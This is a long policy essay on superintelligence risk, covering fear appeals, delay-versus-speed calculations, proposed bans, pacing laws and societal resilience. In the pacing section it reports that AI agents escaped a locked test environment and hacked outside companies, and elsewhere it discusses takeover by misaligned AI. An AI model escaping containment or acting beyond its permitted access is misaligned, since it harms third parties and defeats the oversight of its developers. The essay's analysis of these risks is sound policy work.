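These experiments cannot show how a society would respond to an unprecedented danger. They mostly concerned familiar health threats, such as smoking and HIV, for which doctors already knew what people should do. Participants were about 23 years old on average. Only 71 of the 248 samples in the larger meta-analysis included any measure of how afraid people felt, so the results tell us more about frightening messages than about fear itself.

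The biggest difference is that making superintelligence safe, unlike getting a tetanus vaccination, is not something one person can do. Environmental messages are the closest comparison because they also concern shared problems, but the evidence on them is mixed. Bigsby and Albarracín found an effect of only 0.06 across 11 comparisons, whereas Tannenbaum and colleagues found 0.24 across 13 samples that also covered other social issues. Even if such messages had a large effect on individuals, a legislature or a company might respond differently.

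Witte's model is still useful because it directs attention to the responses that people think they have. A voter can support a law and an engineer can resign, but a very rich person can also try to build the technology himself. According to *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (Goertzel, 2026), Bostrom's book alarmed Musk after 2014, and he then tried to build the kind of AI it described and control as much of it as he could. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) notes an older precedent, in which the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons with detailed claims about the physics and about what American institutions should do. Their warning came with a feasible response, and it helped start the programme that built the bomb.

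Fear can lead people to act in ways that add to the danger. If people believe that a rival will build superintelligence anyway, a frightening message may make them race, because racing looks feasible and restraint looks hopeless. A warning about AI is more likely to help if it comes with a response that would reduce the danger and that its audience could carry out.

### Does alarm cause paralysis or fatalism?

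Diamandis claims that fear shuts down planning, and he bases this on the work of the neuroscientist Amy Arnsten. In his summary, stress chemicals such as norepinephrine and cortisol take the prefrontal cortex "offline". People use this part of the brain to plan and solve complex problems, and without it their attention shrinks to the next few minutes.

Stress does impair planning, but Arnsten's research mainly covers stress that its subjects cannot control, much of it in short episodes. A legislator who worries about AI for a year has time to sleep, ask for evidence and change course. Diamandis's argument applies better to engineers who have an hour to decide whether to shut down a model, and to people who live in constant dread, since long-lasting stress also harms thinking. It supports giving frightened people some control over the danger, as Witte's model does, but not keeping them unworried.

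Some of the most worried people plan constantly. In a long, carefully qualified post in November 2026, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote that there was perhaps a 20% chance that misaligned AI would disrupt normal life within a year, through death, enslavement or collateral damage. Wennerberg (2026) argues in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* that this composure partly explains why the public doesn't believe such warnings, because most people who expected extinction so soon would be frantic. Protesters who chain themselves to OpenAI's gates are easier to believe but also easier to dismiss as mad. Researchers like Shlegeris show that people can judge the danger grave and still plan, but they don't prove that fear is harmless, since people who cannot stay calm probably leave such work.

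According to the subtitle of Pinker's open letter, doomerism "may be counterproductive". He had explained why in a passage of his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, which *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* quotes. If humanity is doomed, he asked, why would anyone sacrifice anything to reduce the risks? He cited a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the future looked grim and that "we have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love".

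This is weak evidence of fatalism. The survey did not track whether people became less active after hearing warnings, and gloomy people may be more likely to agree with gloomy statements. People who focus on looking after their families can also vote for safety laws. Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley, who conducted the survey, reported that across the whole sample, more people agreed that humanity must transform its way of life to create a better future than agreed with the statement Pinker quotes. Pinker's argument works best against people who say that doom is certain. MIRI says that governments can still prevent it, which gives its readers a reason to act.

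Alexander rejects Pinker's dismissal of the danger, and his reply begins with the question of whether AI will surpass people. That question bears on whether fear is warranted, while Pinker's point about fatalism concerns whether fear is useful. Alexander could therefore be right about the danger and Pinker right about fatalism. In that case, people would need a way to tell the truth about the danger that did not make them give up.

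### Whether companies profit from alarm

Others think alarm mainly benefits the companies that build AI. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025), O’Sullivan argues that executives who warn of catastrophe present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians. In his view, this attracts investment, keeps regulation weak and distracts from the people AI already harms, such as warehouse workers under algorithmic surveillance. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) similarly describes the threat of superintelligence as a speculative hypothesis that a financial bubble has amplified.

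Companies have an interest in making their products sound powerful, but they could do this by promising cures for cancer, without warning that the products might kill people. O'Sullivan's evidence also partly undercuts the claim that AI companies use alarm to escape regulation. He complains that the American executive order of 2023 placed its most forceful new duties on the developers of the largest models, who had to share technical information with the government and show that their models stayed within safety limits. These companies might still have preferred such rules to others, especially if smaller competitors could not afford to comply.

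In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three experiments testing whether talk of extinction crowds out concern about present harms. The 10,800 participants read headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them more than catastrophe throughout. These results count against O'Sullivan's claim as far as the public is concerned, but they don't settle what happens in a parliament, where time spent on one subject leaves less for others.

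A warning can be both self-serving and true, as Samrat X and Sharma (2026) point out in *The men building AI want us to fear it*. The motive is a reason to look for evidence from people who don't stand to gain, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. It may also make the warning less effective. Tannenbaum and colleagues expected frightening messages to work better from benevolent sources than from self-interested ones, but they could not test this because too few studies described their sources.

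### Public concern and the warnings of September 2026

The American public was already uneasy before the warnings of 2026. In a Pew Research Center survey in June 2025, 50% of adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 10% were more excited than concerned. Their concern was not necessarily about superintelligence, since half of adults also expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute that autumn, 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it had been shown to be safe, or should never build it. The institute campaigns for such limits, so its choice of questions may have affected the result. Given this baseline, finding that most people were worried after September 2026 would not show that the warnings had worried them.

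The warnings began on 8 September, when Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", as Franzen reports. The next day several Anthropic employees said publicly that AI could kill billions of people, which Newport says set off "a tsunami of media attention and anxious discussion". On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development, and Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon backed him. Goertzel says the White House had pushed back by 14 September.

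Within days, the warnings changed what executives said, but it is much less clear that they changed what anyone did. OpenAI's pause later that month and Anthropic's suspension of internet access in its evaluations were responses to incidents with the companies' own models, and METR's work inside Anthropic had begun before the warnings. Two actions on 22 November are more likely to have been an effect of the warnings. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an internal measure of the company's progress in training and proposed the shared limits that Diamandis supports. But a proposal is only a first step, and Pachocki may have been responding to the same technical progress that alarmed Coxon.

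To show that the warnings led to preparation, researchers would need to know what companies and governments had planned before 8 September and what they did afterwards. Minutes of meetings would help if they recorded who had raised the warnings and whether the decision then changed. Researchers could also compare, for example, legislatures that had similar plans in August but heard much more or much less about the warnings in September. An experiment could test Witte's model on officials who can do something about AI, by giving some a description of the danger alone and others the same description with a workable policy, then recording which group acted.

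Whether a catastrophe happens would be a poor test of whether the fear of it was justified. Nielsen observes that any sufficiently strong argument for an existential risk will probably make people act in ways that avert it. Jonas similarly said that it would be unfair to mock alarmists when things turn out well, since their warnings may have prevented the harm. But things might also turn out well because the danger was never great. If laboratories adopt Pachocki's limits and nothing terrible happens, people will still need a record of what the models could have done without those limits to judge whether the danger was real.

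## Whether to build it soon, later or not at all

Limits like the ones Pachocki proposed make sense only if people can influence whether or when superintelligence arrives. Somebody has to build it, but much writing about "anticipating" superintelligence assumes that it will come whatever people do.

### Is it inevitable?

Vinge made the usual argument that anyone who stops building superintelligence merely lets someone else build it first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the laboratories' position in similar terms. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced.

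The claim that a race is inevitable fits rivals who mainly fear losing customers or military power. It fits less well if the race could kill the winner too. A government that puts the chance of extinction at 50% would rather hold back than win, provided that its rival also holds back. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and the players need a way to check on each other more than they need punishments. Whether a race is inevitable therefore depends partly on how dangerous the racers think it is.

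In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher says he believes the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence. People now have to extrapolate to see the danger, but if progress is gradual, they will later be able to see it in what existing systems can do. Ord's argument is weakest if takeoff is fast, because the persuasive evidence might then come too late for a treaty. He also thinks an immediate deal on AI that improves itself would be harder to reach.

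Even if someone will eventually build superintelligence, competition does not determine when. A delay from 2028 to 2035 would matter a great deal if people used the seven years well.

### The price of a year's delay

Delay also causes deaths. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day. That is about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of a population of 8.2 billion.

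Suppose that superintelligence would end all deaths at once if it went well and kill everyone if it went badly. A year's delay would then lead to the deaths of at most 0.76% of the people now alive, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.76 percentage points. The threshold is slightly lower if we account for those who die during the delay but would have died in the catastrophe anyway, and is about 0.6 points when the risk of extinction is 20%.

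Someone who puts the risk at 10% should therefore favour a year's delay if the extra work would remove about a fourteenth of that risk, but for someone who puts it at 1%, the work would have to remove about three quarters of it.

Repeating the same calculation for each year shows how long to wait. If the risk starts at 20% and safety work removes a tenth of what remains each year, people alive at the start have the best chance of surviving if the launch is delayed ten years, by which time the risk has fallen to 7%. About 7% of them would die during the wait. On average, 86% would survive both the wait and the launch, compared with 80% if the launch came at once.

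| Risk at the start | Work removes 1% of the remaining risk a year | Removes 10% a year | Removes 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No delay | 4 years | 3 years |
| 20% | No delay | 10 years | 4 years |
| 50% | 15 years | 19 years | 6 years |

The longest waits are in the middle column, where safety work is moderately productive. If safety work achieves almost nothing, waiting mostly wastes lives, and if it is very productive, a long wait is unnecessary because the work is soon finished.

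### Changing the assumptions

A superintelligence might not end all deaths. If it added only 20 years to each life, a person who died waiting for it would lose those 20 years, while extinction would take about 60 years from the average person, the 40 they already have left plus the added 20. The threshold would then fall to about 0.25 points. Delay also does less harm if weaker AI systems find many of the cures in the meantime.

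Counting future generations changes the threshold more, because a year's delay would barely affect them but extinction would prevent them from ever living. If someone thinks that future people matter nine times as much in total as everyone now alive, the threshold falls to a tenth of its original value, or 0.076 points. Many philosophers object that never existing harms nobody, and on their view the original threshold stands.

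Caring about the distant future does not justify delaying superintelligence for ever, because humanity faces other dangers. Suppose nuclear war and engineered diseases had a 0.1% chance of causing human extinction each year, and superintelligence would remove that danger. Waiting would then make extinction less likely only while each year of delay cut the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. Binder (2021) weighed the two kinds of danger this way in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few per cent from AI could be a rational gamble for humanity.

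All of this assumes that people use the delay to make AI safer. If they don't, each year of delay leads to 62 million deaths without reducing the danger from AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), treats the productivity of safety research as the main unknown in any plan to slow AI. Gan imagines a regulator who promises to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe at roughly 1% and to delay AI by no more than a year. In his example, the final model's risk would be 57 times the cap without new safety work. Bringing it under the cap would take at least 17 months, even if a laboratory used all its computing power for safety research, and the plan allows 30 months for everything. The regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes. His starting figures are the AI Futures Project's judgements, so the example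 shows how the quantities are related but does not predict what will happen.

Gan also shows why a delay might sacrifice less than it seems to. In his example, a laboratory's computing power quadruples every year, and it normally uses half to make models more capable. After a year of working on safety first, it can repeat its original schedule with an eighth of its computing power and use much of the rest for more safety work. A version of this plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service.

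The last complication is that a rival might build it first. Suppose the leading developer's system has a 20% chance of causing extinction, a year's pause would cut this to 15%, and a less careful rival's system would have a 30% chance. The pause is then worthwhile only if the rival's chance of getting there first is below about 28%. Gan reports the AI Futures Project's estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. If so, the leader could pause for a few months fairly safely but would need the rival's agreement to pause for several years.

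### Bostrom's case for a short wait

Bostrom's 2014 book did much to spread alarm about superintelligence, but in his 2026 paper he mainly warns against waiting too long to build it. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation, because everyone now alive will die without some medical breakthrough. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which a healthy person takes a pointless risk.

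He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People have on average about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years, so launching would lengthen the average life unless the chance of extinction were above 97%. This threshold applies only when the alternative is never launching. Launching now is much harder to justify when the alternative is launching in five years.

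When Bostrom allows for delay, he finds the same pattern as in the table above, but with much shorter waits. If the risk is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of it each year, his formula gives a wait of about eight months instead of ten years. The main reason is that he turns an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. At that rate, 205 million people would die next year. The real number is less than a third of that, because most people now alive are young enough to have decades left. Using the actual death rate of 0.76% in his formula lengthens the wait to about eleven years. The real answer is probably a little shorter, since today's population would age during the wait. His more elaborate models also start from 2.5%, so the short pauses he derives from them would probably lengthen as well.

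His point about when to pause does not depend on that number. Researchers can study only a system's weaker predecessors until the system itself exists. They can then test it and use it to help with safety research, which he expects to progress very rapidly for weeks or months and fairly fast for about another year. He therefore recommends moving quickly until developers have the system, then pausing before they deploy it fully, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would base the length of the pause on test results.

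In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. He had argued in 2003 that someone who cares about all future people could accept very long delays. He says the later paper does not by itself support any policy, but a critic in the LessWrong discussion of it expected people to quote it in favour of acceleration. The mathematician Olle Häggström read it as favouring acceleration, and in *Full speed ahead* he called such acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

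Another weakness of the surgery comparison is that a patient decides for himself, while a launch would affect everybody, including those who refused. Bostrom accepts that the old and the sick have reason to want superintelligence sooner than the young and healthy do, and he thinks giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier date. This argument about fairness does not give a company the right to decide for everyone.

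### Jones on wealth and longer lives

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asked how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster economic growth. His first model compares the value of staying alive with the value of getting richer. Americans typically value a year of life at about six times what a person consumes in a year. If AI made the economy grow by 10% a year, with a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, the growth rate would be ten times the risk. In this model, people should then keep using AI until they were rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption.

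In Jones's model, how long people should run the AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as they get richer. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, they should run it for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer but accepting a one in three chance of extinction. If well-being instead approaches a ceiling, as Jones thinks more plausible, they should stop within four and a half years and accept a risk of at most about 4%. And if the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they shouldn't start at all. Jones says he made up both percentages, so the useful result is how sharply the answer changes between them.

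In a second model, people face the whole risk at once. The table compares its results with Bostrom's for the choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. The ranges for Jones cover two assumptions about how quickly well-being levels off.

| Model | What people gain if all goes well | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | 97% |
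| Bostrom | 60 years of life instead of 40 | 33% |
| Jones | Economic growth of 10% a year | 1.9% to 4.9% |
| Jones | Unlimited wealth at once | 2.6% to 7.1% |
| Jones | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 26.5% to 29% |

Even unlimited wealth cannot do much for someone who already lives comfortably, so wealth alone justifies very little risk, while longer life justifies far more. The case for hurrying therefore rests mostly on medicine, and its strength depends on how likely superintelligence is to extend lives much sooner than other research could.

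Jones also found that caring more about future generations can raise the acceptable risk, to above 90% in one case, because every later generation would enjoy the longer lives. In the simple model of delay, future people made waiting more attractive. The results differ because Jones's second model offers no chance to build the AI later. If people can build it later, most future generations will get the longer lives anyway, and this reason for taking a huge risk now disappears. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while the risk can still be lowered.

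In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) reasons that people would pay about $100,000 each to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than a year's output per person. He finds that spending at least 1% of GDP every year on reducing the risk from AI is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations are given no weight. A government that thinks delay would do too much harm still has a strong reason to pay for safety research.

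### Prohibition until it is safe

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence that called for a ban on developing it until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could proceed "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from both left and right, had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. A signatory writing in Asia Times stressed that the statement called for a global ban and not a temporary pause, though the ban could end if both conditions were met.

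Supporters of prohibition argue that it puts the burden of proof on those who want to take the risk. They don't want to give up AI as a whole. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* says that AI tools could help people flourish and solve pressing problems. If that is right, a ban on superintelligence would leave many of the medical benefits available.

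The conditions are strict, however. In the worked example, people who care only about those now alive would stop waiting once the risk fell to about 7%, long before scientists could agree that the system was safe. The statement's standard suits someone who gives a lot of weight to future generations. It could also turn a temporary ban into a permanent one. Bostrom points out that if the people in charge are never very old or very sick, they may always prefer to wait a little longer.

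Governments have banned things that did not yet exist, although some critics object that this cannot be done sensibly. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbade nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had stationed one there, and a ban is easier to agree on when nobody has to give anything up. But superintelligence is harder to identify than a nuclear weapon, because nobody can test whether a system exceeds the best humans in practically every field until someone has built it. A workable law would have to forbid something that inspectors can recognise earlier.

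Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed limits on computing power in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). In *A Narrow Path* (2024), Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, and his co-authors proposed a 20-year prohibition on superintelligence and bans on particular dangerous abilities, such as improving other AI systems at machine speed. Such rules would stop some harmless systems. Limits on computing power would also need regular tightening, because better methods let developers achieve the same results with less of it.

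The objection that nobody could verify a ban is more serious. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. Frontier AI is easier to find than a germ laboratory because it needs specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Bostrom suggests that inspectors could check that the largest AI centres were idle during a short international pause. But during a longer one, chips and methods would keep improving, and someone might eventually build a dangerous system on equipment too ordinary to monitor.

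A pause can be worthwhile even if verification is imperfect. In the example with a careless rival, it was worthwhile as long as the rival's chance of building superintelligence first was no more than 28%. A treaty that usually caught cheats could keep the chance that low for a year or two, though perhaps not for twenty. Bostrom also warns that a body powerful enough to police the world's computing could itself become oppressive.

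### Pacing

Others want to slow development without stopping it. In late July 2026, employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the letter's signatories. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, later counted about 1,337 names.

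The letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI responded that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Mowshowitz argues that it will be too late if people do not lay the groundwork in advance. This is a sound argument for building the tools even if they may never be needed, because a government cannot set up inspections in a week.

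Amodei went further in two essays. In the first, from September, he argued that slower progress could give safety work another year or two, and that today's models make such work far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan notes that this is a reason for optimism but not a number a regulator can rely on. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), proposed a law for the leading laboratories that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Laboratories would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Over five generations of models, these waits would add 10 to 15 months, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up.

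By early December, Congress had three bills before it. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also place government evaluators inside companies and could limit how fast capabilities grow.

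None of them would override stronger state laws. In July, by contrast, the sponsors of the first FRONTIER bill wanted uniform national standards to avoid rules that differ from state to state, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Requiring approval before release would do little about the models that companies use only internally, and an intelligence explosion would begin with those models. The SAFE AI Act comes closer to addressing this problem, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it immediately, they would start in mid-2028, after the date by which the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher.

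Pacing is also harder to verify than a complete halt. An inspector can see whether a data centre is running. To enforce a minimum share of computing power for safety research, the inspector must judge whether a given experiment makes models safer or more capable, and many do both. A cap on risk is even harder to verify, because someone has to estimate the risk.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a cold reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called them "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. The suspicion is reasonable because Amodei runs one of the leading AI companies. Rules that slow everyone down could preserve its lead, and expensive licences could keep new competitors out.

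But a company that sincerely wanted to slow down would also ask for rules that bind its rivals, because it would lose ground if it slowed alone. We can therefore infer little about the motive from the request, and more from the details of the law. It would be strange for a company seeking protection to choose rules that exempt small developers, use independent evaluators and let the government stop the leading company's training. Amodei's plan includes that power to stop training. Congress can also reduce the danger of capture by having people with no stake in Anthropic write the rules.

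### Carrying on at full speed

The strongest reasons for continuing quickly are the 62 million deaths a year and the chance that a slowdown will go wrong. Bostrom lists many ways it could. A pause might come too early and discredit later ones, drive research into military programmes, or let unused chips and methods build up and cause a sudden leap when it ends. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully and keep it short. They count less against a pause that uses its computing power for safety and has a set end.

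Speed can also make a later pause practical, because a developer that is well ahead can stop for several months to test its system without being overtaken. Bostrom finds such a pause relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends by itself. He says it is currently unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is a matter of months.

The plan to hurry now and pause later works only if someone does pause, when stopping is hardest. Ord warns that once AI begins to improve itself, the first laboratory to reach that point could quickly gain the equivalent of a lead of many years, which gives every laboratory more reason to race for it. A developer that intends to pause would have to commit to it in advance, for instance by giving outside evaluators the power to halt its training. Without such a commitment, Bostrom's model does not support going faster, because the pause provides much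 of the safety.

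## What a society would have to do to be prepared

A delay is worthwhile only if people use it to prepare, and somebody has to be able to tell whether they have. A household can check its fire preparations by testing the smoke alarm and timing how long everyone takes to reach the street. Plans for advanced AI tend to be vaguer. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (2026) reports that the vast majority of 386 experts wanted a highly coordinated "resilience infrastructure" led by institutions. They may well be right, but nobody could tell when such an infrastructure was finished.

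Outsiders can check a plan if it names a danger, a responsible body, a task and a date, and if it could fail some test. For example, a plan could require every hospital to show by June, in an unannounced drill, that it can treat emergencies for a week without its computers. A goal such as "hospitals should become more resilient" is too vague to check.

### A century in a decade

In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse published the most systematic account of what society would need to prepare for. They expect AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Once the AI total rivals the human total, the two combined will grow at roughly AI's rate.

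"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates rapid technological progress by imagining that everything from 1925 to 2025 happened in the decade after 1925. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the actual negotiations, later wrote that if they'd had only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

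If people sped up along with their technology, only the dates would change. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest a second version, in which technology advances at its historical speed but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

The thought experiment illustrates what such an acceleration would do, but it isn't evidence that one will happen. Bottlenecks could prevent it, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect much less acceleration in drug development, where experiments are slow, than in mathematics. But their point about decisions doesn't depend on the exact figure, since even a threefold acceleration would have cut the missile crisis from thirteen days to about four.

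### Problems other than takeover

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a development a "grand challenge" if how it is handled could change the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth. The term covers more than existential risks. For example, it would include a technology that let a dictatorship permanently seize 1% of the world's resources, even though most of humanity's prospects would survive. Their list includes a takeover by misaligned AI, which they consider neglected, but most of it concerns what people might do with AI that works as intended.

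Some of the dangers are weapons. Engineered pathogens could spread faster than natural ones and kill more of the people they infect. Automated factories could multiply nuclear arsenals. By one calculation, a beetle-sized armed drone for every living person would fit into one large aircraft hangar. That calculation covers only volume, not how the drones would find their targets or carry enough power to reach them.

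Other dangers concern who holds power and for how long. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can desert, but an automated army would not, and a regime could keep replacing its AI staff with copies of one perfectly loyal model. Countries that skimp on safety might grow faster than those that don't, which would push the careful ones to skimp too. The Earth receives only about half a billionth of the Sun's output, so whoever first built industry in space could become far more powerful than everyone else without attacking anyone.

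AI could also damage people's ability to reason about these problems, by persuading them of falsehoods or by making them so wary of persuasion that they ignore good advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the overall effect on reasoning to be positive. They cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted a couple of months. Their other challenges include the moral status of digital minds, the danger of wasting the new wealth, and problems nobody has thought of yet.

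### Which problems can wait

Someone who expects superintelligence might object that nearly all of this can wait. A misaligned system would take over and the other problems wouldn't matter, while an aligned one would solve them better than people can.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some kinds of work can wait for more capable AI. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, a chemist who searches for drugs by hand today will make a difference only until that happens. They would postpone most work on nanotechnology for the same reason. But they think people should start now on any problem that will arise before aligned superintelligence can help with it. For example, a small group might use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country. People could not then expect a later superintelligence to restore democracy, because the group would control it.

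Work is also urgent when the chance to do it will disappear. A treaty can take years to negotiate, and a politician elected this year may still be in office when the important decisions come. The United States and China don't yet know who will win the race to superintelligence. Most governments would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power to a 20% chance of all of it, so both countries have reason to agree now that the winner will share power. Once one of them has won, it will no longer have that reason.

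Early work can make AI's help arrive sooner, reach more people or be of better quality. In 2025, civil servants doing sensitive work in the United States and Britain could not easily use the best models available to the public. A government that has not changed its rules for buying and securing software may have to manage an intelligence explosion without the tools its citizens have.

The test works better on tasks than on whole problems. Almost every problem on the list has some part that cannot wait, so testing whole problems rules out very little. In biosecurity, for instance, governments should stockpile masks beforehand because factories need months to make a billion of them, but nobody can design a vaccine against a pathogen that does not yet exist.

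The test also assumes that aligned superintelligence will arrive. MIRI expects alignment to fail with present methods, so it has little reason to spend time on the ownership of asteroids. Someone who expects AI to change society over decades might also put off the question, because there would be time for ordinary diplomacy.

One of their proposals, which would be easy to check, is that people agree in advance on an event that marks the start of the intelligence explosion, such as AI automating half the labour of machine-learning researchers. Otherwise each advance may look too modest to justify a response. Anthropic's figure of 26% for August 2026 counts work that Claude led under supervision, which isn't the same as automating it. Governments that wanted such a trigger would therefore have to settle soon how to measure automation.

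### How adaptation works

Governments and companies can try to control which AI systems exist and who may use them. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that this will get harder as AI gets cheaper. The computing needed to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3. Bernardi and colleagues therefore want more adaptation, meaning reducing the harm a given AI ability does once people have it.

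"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" describes harm as a chain of five stages: somebody develops an ability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Adaptation can interrupt the last three stages. "Avoidance" makes dangerous use harder or more costly, "defence" stops the use from causing harm, and "remedy" limits the damage once harm has occurred.

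Suppose that a criminal gang uses an AI agent to break into hospital computers, lock the patient records and demand a ransom.

| Link in the chain | What happens | What people can do |
|---|---|---|
| Development and spread | A company trains a model that is good at finding flaws in software, and the gang gets access to it | Train the model to refuse such requests, and give hospitals' security staff access first |
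| Use | The agent looks for hospitals with outdated software | Avoidance: pursue gangs across borders, and make ransoms hard to collect |
| Initial harm | The agent enters a network and locks the records | Defence: use AI to find and repair the flaws first, and keep medical devices on a separate network |
| Wider effects | Ambulances go elsewhere, surgeons postpone operations and some patients die | Remedy: restore records from offline copies, work on paper, and send patients to other hospitals |

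Several modest measures can achieve a lot together because their effects multiply. Suppose gangs launch 200 cyberattacks a year on a country's hospitals, one in ten succeeds, and each success shuts down a hospital's computers for ten days. That makes 200 days of disruption a year. If AI lets the gangs launch 1,000 attacks a year, the total rises to 1,000 days. Then suppose policing prevents a fifth of the attacks, better security halves the success rate, and good backups cut each outage to three days. The total falls to 800 × 5% × 3 = 120 days, which is less than the 200 days before the gangs had AI.

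These measures would go out of date, so Bernardi and colleagues recommend continually repeating three steps. People identify and assess a threat, then find and compare possible responses, then carry out the best ones and measure whether they worked. For the hospitals, a health ministry would first collect reports of attempted break-ins and pay testers to try the newest models on a copy of a hospital's network. It would then estimate how many days of disruption each measure would prevent for the same money. After paying for the best ones, it would hold drills and send the testers back, and it would start again if a newer model got in.

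The cycle fails if the threat changes faster than people can complete it. A hospital that takes two years to replace its outdated software will never catch up with attackers whose tools improve every six months. It should spend more on measures that work however the attackers got in, such as offline backups and practice working on paper. Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can keep carrying out this cycle well, though this is only one part of its ability to withstand and recover from harm. They admit that people can be slow to act even when they know what to do, as when governments took decades to reduce smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

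### Resilience as the main defence

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan want to make resilience central to how society deals with AI. Kapoor and colleagues call it "the most neglected component" of a portfolio of defences, of which alignment is only one. In November 2026 they founded STABL, a research organisation, to study how advanced AI affects institutions and how to make society more resilient. Their proposal is more a research programme than a list of measures, but Kapoor and Narayanan have given the details elsewhere.

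In a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan compare resilience with nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous abilities out of most people's hands. They call nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single barrier. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to make, but the methods for building AI are well known, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. A government that seriously tried to contain AI would have to license models, restrict downloads and perhaps control the movement of researchers. If restrictions delay the spread of dangerous abilities by only a few months, they argue, the urgent task is to build defences for when that delay ends.

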